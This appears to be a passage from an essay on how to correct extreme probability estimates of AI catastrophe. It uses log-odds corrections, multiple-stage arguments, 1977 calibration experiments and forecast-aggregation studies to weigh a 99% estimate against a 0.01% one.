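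If the pessimist and the optimist share a wrong starting point, correcting it moderates only one of them. For a shift to moderate both, each must have a bias that pushes outwards. Ord and colleagues describe a plausible bias of this kind. People who build a model with a desired answer in mind tend to get that answer, which is safety for a technology's advocate and danger for a protester. But bias can push inwards too. Someone who privately believes 50% but says 5% to avoid sounding like a crank has divided the odds by 19, and correcting for that would raise the estimate. Applying a shift requires knowing the factor as well as the direction, and nobody asking for humility about AI has offered a factor, so the shift is the hardest of the formulas to justify for this subject.

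### Random error in the log-odds

Sometimes there is no particular flaw, and the person is just a noisy instrument. Suppose each claim has a right log-odds, the figure that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence, and the stated log-odds equal that figure plus an error that is as likely to be high as low. Across comparable claims, the right figures have mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ². If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess at the right figure is

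best log-odds = m + s × (stated log-odds − m), with s = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is the slope correction, with m as the anchor. The slope s is the share of the variation in stated figures that comes from real differences between claims. It is one half when the noise is as large as the real variation and close to 1 when the noise is negligible, in which case the correction barely changes the stated figure.

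After shrinking, an error with variance sσ² remains around the best guess. The probability of the event is the average of the probabilities across that range, for the same reason that the formula for a flawed argument averages two probabilities. Equal errors up and down in log-odds change the probability by unequal amounts. From a starting figure of 0.01%, an error of 3 units downwards gives 0.0005% and an error of 3 units upwards gives 0.2%. Their average is 0.1%, ten times the starting figure.

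If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, a typical error is about 20-fold in the odds. We can isolate the effect of averaging by assuming that the right answers are so widely spread that s is practically 1. Averaging numerically over the whole bell curve then changes 99% to 90.6% and 0.01% to 0.47%. About half of that 0.47% comes from the chance, below 1%, that the right figure is above 10%.

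With more typical claims, shrinkage and averaging both apply. If the right answers also have a standard deviation of 3 and centre on even odds, s is one half. Shrinkage alone takes 99% to 90.9%, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty takes it to 80%. The same two steps take the optimist's 0.01% to 0.99% and then to 4.9%. Noise that large would justify a bigger concession than either of the original moves.

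Lichtendahl and colleagues show that, in the version of their model that uses normal curves throughout, uncertainty with variance v divides every score by √(1 + v), so averaging over it is exactly a slope on that scale. In log-odds, averaging is only roughly a slope. An error of σ = 3 acts like a slope of 0.49 at 99% and 0.58 at 0.01%. For very small probabilities, averaging becomes a shift that multiplies the odds by e^(σ²/2). When σ is 3, that factor is 90, so one in a billion would rise only to 90 in a billion.

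The next table adds that one-in-a-billion estimate to the two examples. The slope is based on even starting odds, the bias moves each estimate towards its nearer extreme, and the random error excludes shrinkage.

| Error | Setting | 99% | 0.01% | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed argument | 2% chance, fallback 50% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Flawed argument | 2% chance, fallback 10% | 97.2% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
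| Evidence counted twice | slope ½ | 90.9% | 0.99% | 0.003% |
| Bias towards the extreme | factor of 10 | 90.8% | 0.10% | 0.000001% |
| Random error | standard deviation 3 | 90.6% | 0.47% | 0.000009% |

Correcting for double counting, bias or random error brings the pessimist's estimate to about 91%, but the same corrections give results that differ by a factor of more than 3,000 when applied to an estimate of one in a billion. Only allowing for a flawed argument sets a floor on the corrected probability, because the argument's chance of being wrong does not shrink as its conclusion becomes more extreme. If errors follow a bell curve, enormous mistakes are extremely rare. That is a strong and probably false assumption about human reasoning, but an optimist who accepts it can keep a very small estimate.

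### Long chains of steps

An optimist can reply that 0.01% comes from a long list of requirements rather than a feeling of certainty. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out such requirements as a chain that runs from a hazardous AI process through real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention and a civilisation-scale catastrophe to failed recovery and a permanent end. They hold that every link needs its own argument, and they decline to estimate a probability for the whole chain.

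Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid even if the steps are dependent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find that hard to do. For example, four steps at 10% each multiply to 0.01%. But if the first step happened, the optimist's picture of the world would already be wrong in an important way, and the later steps might then deserve 50% each. The product would be 1.25%, or 125 times as large. Treating the steps as independent is another form of the double-counting error, because it counts the optimist's reassuring picture four times.

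In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses Nate Silver's forecast of August 2015 to illustrate the problem. Silver, a statistician, listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Each success had been evidence about whether Trump would pass the next stage. Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome and like middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can drive the product towards zero.

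Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were conditional and that one path really was much more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since one surprising nomination cannot show that stage-by-stage estimates are usually too low.

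The clearest AI version of the chain is in *AI Survival Stories*, where Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, powerful systems could have goals that leave humans alone, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. For the risk to be 0.01%, each layer must have a 90% chance of holding even after every earlier one has failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence in these layers.

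*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how dependence between layers raises such a product. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if those systems have acceptable goals. If half of the hope for oversight rests on that, then once the goals have gone wrong, oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Applied to the optimist's layers, the same reasoning cuts the chance that oversight holds from 90% to 45%, and the total risk rises from 0.01% to 0.055%. The risk grows by half when each layer is 50% reliable and more than fivefold when each is 90% reliable, so a hidden dependence distorts an estimate more when the probabilities being multiplied are smaller.

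### Whether probabilities have a floor

None of this rules out probabilities below 1%. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether humanity could last a billion years, AGB, the user who started it, argued that large conjunctions are one kind of event that permits extreme confidence, since 30 fair coins all land heads about once in a billion tries. One respondent objected that people can write almost anything as a huge conjunction. "Humanity goes extinct next year" means that Alice dies, Bob dies, and so on for billions of people, and "Humanity survives a billion years" means that it survives this year, the next, and so on. Writing a claim this way doesn't justify an extreme probability without an argument that the items are independent, because a single cause could make all of them true.

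Another participant, Max Daniel, used the coin example to argue for modesty. If a stranger takes a coin from a pocket and asks for the chance of 30 heads in a row, the answer depends almost entirely on the chance that the coin is rigged. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that it has two heads. The probability of 30 heads is then about 0.01%, over 100,000 times what the fair-coin calculation gives. This calculation again uses the mixture formula, with a fallback of 100%.

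AGB gave a good argument against making this a universal rule. The chance of surviving a billion years is the product of a million chances of surviving one more millennium. If no probability may exceed 99.99%, that product cannot exceed 0.9999 to the millionth power, which is below 10⁻⁴³. Capping the chance for each millennium therefore makes the chance for the whole period absurdly small. At least one of these probabilities must be extreme, so no single floor and ceiling can hold for every event.

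From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a newsletter essay, makes the sharpest case for tiny probabilities. It attacks the habit of giving unprecedented disasters at least a 1% or 5% chance, and argues that probabilities in large systems tend to go to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that forty fair coins all land heads is less than one in a trillion. A large random network with slightly more links than a critical number almost certainly contains a route that visits every point once, while one with slightly fewer almost certainly does not. The essay adds that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns, and concludes that the low-percentage worry about AI has no good basis.

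The mathematics is right, but it describes systems whose position relative to the threshold is known. Someone who is 99% sure that a network has too few links should give the route a probability of about 1%, however sharp the threshold. The essay discusses a similar reply from the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, that a person's reasoning about a large system is itself a small system and goes wrong at ordinary rates. From the New World answers that overturning well-supported patterns takes contrary evidence or a definite methodological flaw, and that critics supply neither. But Ord and colleagues' retraction figures are evidence about flaws that nobody has found yet. A few industrial revolutions could not support 9,999-to-1 confidence about the next one, even if all had followed the pattern exactly.

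Whether an extreme probability is defensible depends on the fallback, the probability one would assign if the argument for it failed. Ord and colleagues accept that people can predict probabilities below one in a million, since lotteries depend on it. A ticket-holder's theory of the lottery might be wrong, but that would be no reason to expect this particular ticket to win, so the fallback is tiny as well. Daniel proposed a useful test, which is to ask how much of one's picture of the world would have to change for the event to become likely. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, fundamental physics would have to be badly wrong, whereas a catastrophe from AI requires only that some disputed forecasts about technology and institutions turn out a certain way. With a fallback of 5%, an argument for 0.01% needs a failure chance below 0.2% for the original figure to make up more than half of the corrected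 one. It is hard to see how anyone could claim that for any argument about AI. A catastrophe estimate of 0.2% or 0.5% is much easier to defend, and it is still under the supposed floor of 1%.

### Estimates near 99%

Chains of steps are just as difficult for pessimists. If catastrophe needs four steps, a 99% conclusion requires a probability of 99.75% for each, given the earlier steps. But if one fact settles all four, a single 99% judgement is enough. The possibility of a common cause, which troubles the optimist, therefore helps the pessimist, who then has to defend that cause.

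Pessimists more often argue that AI could end in disaster in many ways, and that avoiding one leaves the others. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. Seven routes at 50% each give a 99.2% chance of catastrophe if they are independent, but only 50% if one underlying fact decides all seven. A pessimist who lists routes therefore needs an argument for independence, just as an optimist who lists requirements does.

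Most real models mix the two structures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI must arrive, it must take over, and then it must be either badly aligned or, if well aligned, not open to correction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four probabilities at 50%, the total is 18.75%, three times the 6.25% that multiplying all four together would give. The alternatives at the end can raise the total only as far as p₁p₂, so reaching 99% with this model requires being at least 99% sure that transformative AI arrives and takes over.

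Forgotten possibilities can call for a correction in either direction. Grossi notes that a catch-all layer for survival stories nobody has thought of would lower the risk, by an amount that no one can calibrate. If that layer had a 10% chance of saving humanity, 99% would fall to 89.1% and 0.01% would fall to 0.009%. An overlooked route to catastrophe with a 10% chance would raise 99% to 99.1% and 0.01% to 10.0%. Both corrections are linear, the first with an anchor of 0% and the second with an anchor of 100%. Someone who knows only that possibilities have been overlooked can't tell whether to moderate the pessimist's estimate or the optimist's.

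The argument from large systems also supports 99.99% as readily as 0.01%, because if probabilities in such systems go to 0 or 1, the true chance of catastrophe may be close to 1. The remaining uncertainty is the chance of being wrong about which side of the threshold the system is on. For a pessimist, this is the probability of survival, which is already as low as 1% when the probability of catastrophe is 99%.

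These repairs apply only to doubts that the stated figure leaves out. The LessWrong respondent who put doom at 90% or more and reserved the rest for humility had already allowed for the chance that the argument was flawed. Applying the linear weight of 0.184 to that 90% would lower it to 82.7% and count the same doubt twice.

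## What calibration experiments say about the scale

People are often overconfident, and psychologists measure by how much by asking questions with known answers, recording how sure each person is, and counting the mistakes. Most of these experiments use a percentage scale, which leaves little room above 99%, where the correction formulas differ most. But in 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people could give odds of a million to one or more.

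### Odds of a million to one

*Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Scott Plous, describes the first experiment, which used two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0.50 to 1.00. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

The second experiment asked for odds, in case subjects in the first had misunderstood probabilities. It also removed the upper limit, so someone who felt more than 99% sure could write 1,000 to 1 or 1,000,000 to 1. Each of the 66 subjects saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they picked the cause they thought killed more people in the United States and gave the odds that they were right.

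Confidence and accuracy matched fairly well up to odds of about 3 to 1, but accuracy hardly rose between 3 to 1 and 100 to 1. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, not the 99% those odds imply. Accuracy then rose slowly, to 81% at 1,000 to 1, 87% at 10,000 to 1 and 90% at 1,000,000 to 1.

Better instructions did not help much. In the third experiment, 40 new subjects heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and received a chart for converting them into probabilities. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were still right only 83% of the time, compared with 81% for subjects who had no lecture. Odds of 5 to 1 would have matched their accuracy.

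In the fourth experiment, all but three of the 42 subjects said they would bet money on the answers they had put at 50 to 1 or higher, although the bets would have cost them more than $140 in total. In a final experiment, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet and the experimenters played the bets out. Those 13 were wrong on 12% of such answers, and all of them would have lost money if the experimenters had not waived the losses. People evidently meant it when they said they were very sure. It is less clear whether they meant anything different by 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, since both would justify the same bet.

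### Fitting the formulas to the results

The calculations here are new and use only the four percentages from Fischhoff and colleagues' second experiment. They did not fit the three correction formulas to their results. The table shows the setting each formula needs to turn the stated odds into the accuracy people achieved, with even odds as the anchor. A formula that described the errors perfectly would need the same setting in every row.

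| Stated odds | Correct | Linear weight needed | Slope needed | Shift factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 73% | 0.53 | 0.22 | 37 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 81% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 235 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 87% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1,490 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 111,000 |

The shift correction does worst, because the required factor grows 3,000-fold from the top row to the bottom. The linear weight falls by more than half. If we read that weight as the chance that someone who feels sure is really guessing, the people who said a million to one were guessing much less often than those who said 100 to 1. The slope varies least and is almost constant up to 10,000 to 1.

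Fitting each formula to all four rows at once also favours the log-odds scale over the linear one. The best linear correction, with a weight of 0.34, predicts 82.3% correct at 100 to 1 and 83.0% at 1,000,000 to 1, because the stated probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. Observed accuracy rose by 17 points between those odds. A straight line in log-odds, with both a slope and an intercept, comes within 2.5 points of every row. Its slope is 0.13 if the fit minimises squared errors in log-odds, and 0.15 if it minimises squared errors in percentage points.

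This line has a slope of 0.13, and its intercept multiplies the odds by 1.7 in favour of whichever answer the person chose. Keeping the slope but dropping the intercept would lower 99% to 64%, well below the accuracy people achieved. The plain slope correction has no intercept, and its best slope for the four rows is 0.18.

The next table applies these fits to the pessimist and the optimist, treating 0.01% as odds of 9,999 to 1 on the answer "no catastrophe".

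| Correction fitted to the four rows | 99% becomes | 0.01% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight 0.34 | 82.3% | 17.0% |
| Slope 0.18, no intercept | 69.7% | 15.9% |
| Slope 0.13, with intercept | 75.3% | 15.3% |

Unusually, the formulas disagree more about the pessimist than about the optimist. The optimist's odds are almost exactly 10,000 to 1, so we can use the observed accuracy at those odds instead of a formula. People who gave odds of 10,000 to 1 were wrong 13% of the time, and people as sure as the pessimist were wrong 27% of the time.

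All of these corrections are much larger than the moves from 99% to 90% and from 0.01% to 1%, which correspond to a slope of about one half. With that slope, answers given at odds of 100 to 1 would have been correct 91% of the time, and those at 1,000,000 to 1 would have been correct 99.9% of the time. If random error alone explained a slope of 0.2, the noise in people's stated log-odds would have four times the variance of the real differences between questions.

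But no single line fits the whole range. At 3 to 1, where people were right a little over 70% of the time, the plain slope of 0.18 predicts 55%. The line with an intercept fails at even odds, where it predicts 63% for someone who has no idea which answer is right. Accuracy was about the same whether people said 75% or 99%, and rose only above that. Neither a linear correction nor a log-odds slope can produce this pattern.

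The evidence that accuracy keeps rising at the highest odds is also weaker than it looks from the four rows. According to Plous, accuracy was between 85% and 90% for all odds from 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1, so it must have dipped to 85% somewhere in between. A constant accuracy in the high eighties would fit that range about as well as a slow rise. The evidence against the linear formula comes mainly from the 14-point rise between 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1. This part of the curve matters most for comparing the pessimist and the optimist because it covers the range between their levels of confidence.

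### How far the quiz results carry over

Taken literally, the experiment implies that anyone who gives an event a 1% chance should raise it to 27%, which would be absurd advice about a plane crash. In a quiz with two possible answers to each question, a person who knows nothing will be right half the time, so even odds are the correct anchor by design. For most events that people call unlikely, nothing guarantees that even odds are the correct anchor.

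The anchor matters more when the slope is lower. A slope of 0.18 gives the anchor 82% of the weight in log-odds. If the anchor is 1% instead of even odds, the optimist's 0.01% becomes 0.4% and the pessimist's 99% becomes 5%. A correction this strong mostly replaces both people's opinions with the anchor, and the quiz provides no evidence about what the anchor for an AI catastrophe should be.

The strength of the correction also varies with the people and the questions. Plous reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters, who all get regular feedback on their judgements, show little or no overconfidence. For such people the right slope is close to 1, and a slope of 0.18 would make their good forecasts much worse. But physicians diagnosing pneumonia were substantially overconfident, so professional training alone does not prevent overconfidence.

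Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that it is greatest when people do little better than chance. When they asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, average confidence was 68%, but only 53% of the answers were right. The gap shrinks as questions get easier, and people often become underconfident once accuracy passes 80%. This pattern is called the *hard-easy effect*. On an easy set of questions, the right correction would move estimates away from 50%.

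Some psychologists think the choice of questions explains much of this pattern. Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed a theory of when overconfidence and the hard-easy effect appear, disappear and reverse. A quiz could exaggerate overconfidence because people who write quizzes like surprising answers, and an answer is surprising when the usual clues suggest a wrong one. Questions about causes of death may have this problem, because dramatic deaths get more news coverage than common ones.

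Still, errors of this size also occur outside questions with two answers. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed experiments in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the right number. Over nearly 15,000 judgements, the range missed the number 32% of the time. In odds, people's stated confidence was 49 to 1 but their accuracy was about 2.1 to 1, a slope of 0.19 around even odds. Even odds are not a natural anchor for a range of numbers, so the close match with the quiz may be partly luck.

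An older experiment may be more worrying for people who have studied AI risk at length. In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a case history in four parts and asked the same multiple-choice questions after each part. After the first part, their confidence averaged 33% and they answered 26% of the questions correctly. As they read more, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. The study included only 32 people, and the case history may have lacked the facts they needed. Arguments about AI may have the same problem, since a person can read many of them without learning anything that settles the question.

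### Estimating a frequency and judging one's own beliefs

A larger body of evidence seems to favour the log-odds scale more directly. Zhang and Maloney (2012) collected 20 data sets from 12 studies, all they could recover, in which people estimated frequencies, weighed probabilities in gambles or rated their confidence. A straight line in log-odds fitted each set well. The line's formula is the one given earlier for a slope correction with any anchor.

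One of the studies asked people how often each letter appears in written English, where the true figures run from about 13% for "e" to 0.13% for "z". Another involved detecting faint signals. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020) describes the fits as an empirical regularity without a theory behind it. The slope changed from task to task. The same people could have a slope below 1 in one condition and above 1 in another, even when the experimenters mixed the two kinds of trial at random.

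This line converts a true frequency into people's judgment of it, the opposite direction from the slope correction, so it doesn't support that correction despite looking similar. With a slope of 0.6 and an anchor of even odds, people judge a true frequency of 1% to be 6%. Their judgments are too moderate, and correcting them takes a slope of 1/0.6, or 1.67, which makes them more extreme. The 1977 subjects' answers were too extreme, so a correction has to moderate them.

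A person can overestimate small frequencies and still be far too sure of a quiz answer, because the tasks are different. Estimating how common a letter is, or how many dots on a screen are black, means reporting a quantity in the world, while giving odds on a quiz answer means reporting how reliable your own belief is. Statements about AI catastrophe are more like the quiz answers, since nobody has a frequency of catastrophes to look at. So the frequency studies are evidence about which scale the mind seems to use for probabilities, but they give no reason to think that an estimate of 0.01% is too low.

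Calibration experiments are also not a good source of settings. Zhang and colleagues tested 75 people on a dot-counting task and a gambling task that used the same 11 probabilities, and a person's slope in one task did not predict their slope in the other. If slopes don't carry over even between laboratory tasks this similar, we have little reason to expect a slope from a quiz about causes of death to carry over to forecasts about AI.

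### Limits on the log-odds scale

Zhang and colleagues went on to propose a replacement for the straight line, the *bounded log-odds model*. It assumes that the mind has a limited range for representing probabilities, and it works in three steps:

1. The mind converts a probability into log-odds.
2. It cuts off any log-odds outside a lower and an upper limit, and stores the result with some random error.
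3. It pulls the stored value towards an anchor, with a strength that depends on how uncertain that value is.

To test the model, the researchers built 12 versions. Each used a log-odds scale, a linear scale or one based on the work of the economist Drazen Prelec, either with or without limits, and handled uncertainty in one of two ways. The data came from the 75 people in their own experiment and from 10 people in an earlier study who had each priced 165 gambles. The full bounded log-odds model fitted best in both tasks. The log-odds versions also beat the linear and Prelec versions as a group, and the versions with limits beat those without.

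The limits were surprisingly narrow, at probabilities of about 16% and 80% in the dot task and 35% and 85% in the gambling task. Beyond each limit, every probability has the same stored value, so 1% and 5% differ only in how strongly the anchor pulls on them. The model also predicts jumps at the ends of the scale. People treat an impossible event as slightly possible and a certain one as slightly uncertain, which a straight line in log-odds cannot reproduce.

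If this is how people sense probabilities, someone who says 0.01% and someone who says 1% may have much the same sense of how likely the event is and differ only in the number they attach to it. The 101-fold difference in odds would then mean very little. But the experiments used probabilities between 1% and 99%, so they don't directly test the model at 0.01%. The limits also shift with the task, and someone who calculates a small probability doesn't depend on a feeling for its size.

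Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*. In their account, the distortion arises because the brain stores a noisy signal of each probability and makes its best guess by combining that signal with its expectations about which probabilities are common. Their account doesn't require the brain to use log-odds, and they infer the scale from people's answers instead of assuming it.

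The scale they recovered is finest near 0 and 1 and coarsest in the middle. Log-odds have this property too, and a log-odds scale is a special case of the model. When the noise is small and the scale is exactly log-odds, the average error in judging a probability p, leaving aside the effect of expectations, is approximately

2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For very small p this is close to 2σ²p, which means that noise raises every tiny probability by the same proportion. The previous section found the same behaviour in random error far from the middle, where averaging acts like a shift. A linear scale with the same noise everywhere would distort probabilities most at 0 and 1, much as a linear correction does.

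Tong and colleagues compared the models on three kinds of data. In the dot-counting task, with 86 people, their models predicted held-out answers better than the bounded log-odds model did, and a linear scale could not reproduce the pattern of errors. In choices between gambles, with 153 people and 187,150 trials, the freely fitted scale beat both a linear scale and the straight line in log-odds. In the pricing task, all the Bayesian versions beat bounded log-odds, but the freely fitted scale did only marginally better than a linear one.

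They also ran an experiment in which the proportion of dots clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%. The 26 subjects' estimates moved towards whichever cluster was nearer, a pattern that a formula with a single anchor cannot produce. This suggests that people's anchor depends on what they have recently seen, which is another reason not to use even odds as the anchor on the basis of quiz results.

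The evidence from perception therefore favours a scale that is stretched near 0 and 1, though not necessarily the log-odds scale. It is better evidence against the linear scale than the four quiz percentages are, but it is less relevant because it concerns how people perceive probabilities, not how often their confident beliefs are wrong.

### One-in-a-million estimates of AI risk

The Global Priorities Project released an online calculator in which users chose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a drop-down menu, with options from 90% down to 0.01%. Some people complained that 0.01% was much too high and wanted to enter one in a million or one in a billion. A blog essay cited the quiz results in reply, arguing that when people say there is one chance in a million that they are wrong, they are wrong about 5% of the time. It concluded that nobody should claim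 to predict a century of technology with one-in-a-million accuracy.

The essay illustrates how strong the claim is with a million similar predictions. Written out at 25 to a page, they would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and at most one of the predictions could be false. People who deny that a technology is possible have a poor record even over far fewer predictions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that nobody would fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

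The essay adds an argument that doesn't depend on the quiz. Suppose there is a 10% chance that most of the difficulty of building a human-level mind lies in getting as far as a rat's brain, and a 10% chance that researchers get that far this century. This route alone then gives human-level AI a 1% probability. Anyone who says one in a million must give an even lower probability to this route and to every other, including routes they have never considered. The argument works well against very low estimates that AI will arrive, but less well against low estimates of catastrophe, because someone can accept that AI will arrive and still think it probably won't cause a catastrophe.

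The essay's error rates do not all match the 1977 table:

| Stated chance of being wrong | Error rate in the essay | Error rate in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 100 | 20% | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 10% |

The 15% in the last column follows from the low end of the range Plous gives. The essay's lower figures may come from the later experiments, whose subjects did somewhat better. Either way, the discrepancy favours the essay's argument. By the essay's estimate, people who give a probability of one in a million are fifty thousand times as confident as they should be, and the second experiment would raise that multiple to a hundred thousand.

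The essay acknowledges the main limit of this evidence, which is that the experiments used questions with two possible answers. Lotteries are different. Anyone could fill the 27 books with correct predictions that a particular ticket-holder will not win, because they have a model in which a known number of tickets share one prize.

That exception only helps if the model is right. About 150 million Americans are eligible for the presidency, so a careless forecaster could treat them all as equally likely to win and give a leading candidate one chance in 150 million. The essay also describes investment bankers who calculated, just before the 2007 financial crisis, that their trading strategy had one chance in 10¹³⁵ of missing its targets in a given year. The crisis then caused it to miss them. An optimist who gives AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million needs a model as reliable as the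 lottery model, and the chains of steps in the previous section are far less reliable.

Does the argument apply equally to 99%? The calculator's lowest option was odds of 9,999 to 1 against dangerous superintelligence, while its highest was only 9 to 1 in favour. Someone who was 99% sure had no matching option either, but the complaints that the essay answers all came from people with very low probabilities.

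The quiz results do not favour either side, because they describe confidence in an answer, whatever the answer is. Which side's claim looks worse depends on the scale. People who gave odds of 100 to 1, like the pessimist, made about 27 times as many mistakes as they expected. People who gave 10,000 to 1, like the optimist, made about 1,300 times as many, so the optimist's claim looks much worse as a claim about odds. But the people at 100 to 1 were wrong twice as often, so the pessimist's claim looks worse when judged by the chance of being mistaken.

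The essay's other evidence is less balanced. The failed predictions it lists are claims that something could not be built, so they count against people who doubt that powerful AI will arrive but have no bearing on whether such AI would kill everyone. Both sides can also invoke the lottery exception, the pessimist by counting arrangements of atoms and the optimist by listing the conditions that a catastrophe requires, but neither has anything like a lottery's known number of tickets.

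The essay also includes survey evidence that applies to both sides. Of about 1,400 LessWrong readers, around 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in the galaxy, and around 170 were at least 99.9% sure that they do not. Nobody knows the answer, but at least 80 of those 250 people must be wrong. They expected an error rate of at most 0.1%, but their actual rate is at least 32%, which is worse than the 19% for similar odds in the 1977 experiment.

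We can apply the same reasoning to AI before we know the outcome. If equal numbers of people put the chance of catastrophe above 99.9% and below 0.1%, half of them are confident in something that will turn out to be false, though we can't tell from this which half. Someone with much better evidence than the other side could reasonably stay at 99.9%, but they would need a reason to think their evidence is better, and one that the other side could not give just as sincerely.

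## What forecasting records can show near 0% and 100%

Forecasting tournaments avoid the main weakness of the quizzes, because people estimate the chances of real events and the organisers wait to see what happens. Researchers usually recalibrate these forecasts in log-odds, and the slope they settle on is usually above 1. That moves forecasts away from 50%, whereas people ask the pessimist and the optimist to move towards it.

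One practical reason for using log-odds is that applying a slope to them never produces an impossible probability. Moving forecasts outwards with a linear formula can, as with the −5% in the earlier example.

### Why averaged forecasts are too moderate

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a project funded by US intelligence, asked volunteers to forecast events such as a Greek default in July 2011. A 2014 analysis tested five ways to improve on the plain average of the forecasts, on 176 of the project's yes-or-no problems with forecasts from 1,401 people. All five used the linear-in-log-odds function for recalibration. The analysts fitted each method to 90% of the problems and scored it on the rest, repeating this until they had scored every problem.

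| Method | Brier score | Improvement on plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

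Of the five methods, averaging in log-odds did best. Adding separate settings for each person helped little, and the simpler version did better on 131 of the 176 problems. None of the methods used a linear recalibration, so the results support log-odds for averaging but don't show which scale is better for correcting a single estimate.

The fitted settings also depend heavily on the choice of questions. The simpler log-odds method had a slope of 1.16 and roughly halved the odds. It lowered a forecast of 50% to 33%, largely because most of the events did not happen. It would leave the pessimist's 99% almost unchanged and cut the optimist's 0.01% to 0.001%. The analysts also replaced forecasts of 0% with 0.1%, so the optimist's 0.01% is below the figure they used for "impossible".

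Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons in 2014 for making averaged forecasts more extreme. The first is that errors near the ends of the scale mostly move forecasts towards the middle, since someone who should say 98% can be 20 points too low but not 20 points too high. The second is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Baron's group point out, in a remark that Lichtendahl and colleagues quote, that if every forecaster says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

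### Why a crowd's slope does not fit one person

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses a coin example to show that the best combined forecast depends on whether the forecasters have the same information. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one of them, and two people each see a flip of it land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. The best joint forecast is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip but 4/5 if they watched different flips, even though their individual forecasts are the same in both cases.

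If two people each saw one flip, the right slope in log-odds is 1 if they saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones. For ten people who saw ten separate flips, it would be 10, because each person's odds would be 2 to 1 and the combined odds would be 1,024 to 1. For one person who saw one flip, the slope is always 1, because doubling that person's log-odds would count a flip that nobody saw.

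Even for a crowd, applying a slope around 50% can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremity from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence. Their example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters there, with separate evidence, each say 30%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 3.9, so the combined evidence justifies a forecast of 62%. A slope of √3 around 50% would instead lower their average from 30% to 19%. The best combination can also be less extreme than the average if the forecasters share information that the person combining their forecasts lacks.

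Tournament slopes above 1 are consistent with the quiz slopes of about 0.2, because individuals can be overconfident while their average is underconfident. The tournament slopes mostly make up for what averaging loses. Applied to individual forecasts, a slope of √3 would turn the pessimist's 99% into 99.97% and the optimist's 0.01% into one chance in 8.5 million.

Recalibrating one forecaster also can't replace the information that other forecasters add. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) recalibrated individual AI forecasters by fitting a slope and an intercept to each, then compared them with combinations of two forecasters. The best pair outperformed the best recalibrated individual in most of the 16 comparison groups.

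### Gains in the middle of the scale

The 2025 report on *AIA Forecaster*, an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater, comes closer to comparing the two scales directly. The researchers corrected forecasts on ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no questions about future events. Platt scaling with a slope of √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Averaging the log-odds of several runs and applying the same slope gave a score of 0.1085.

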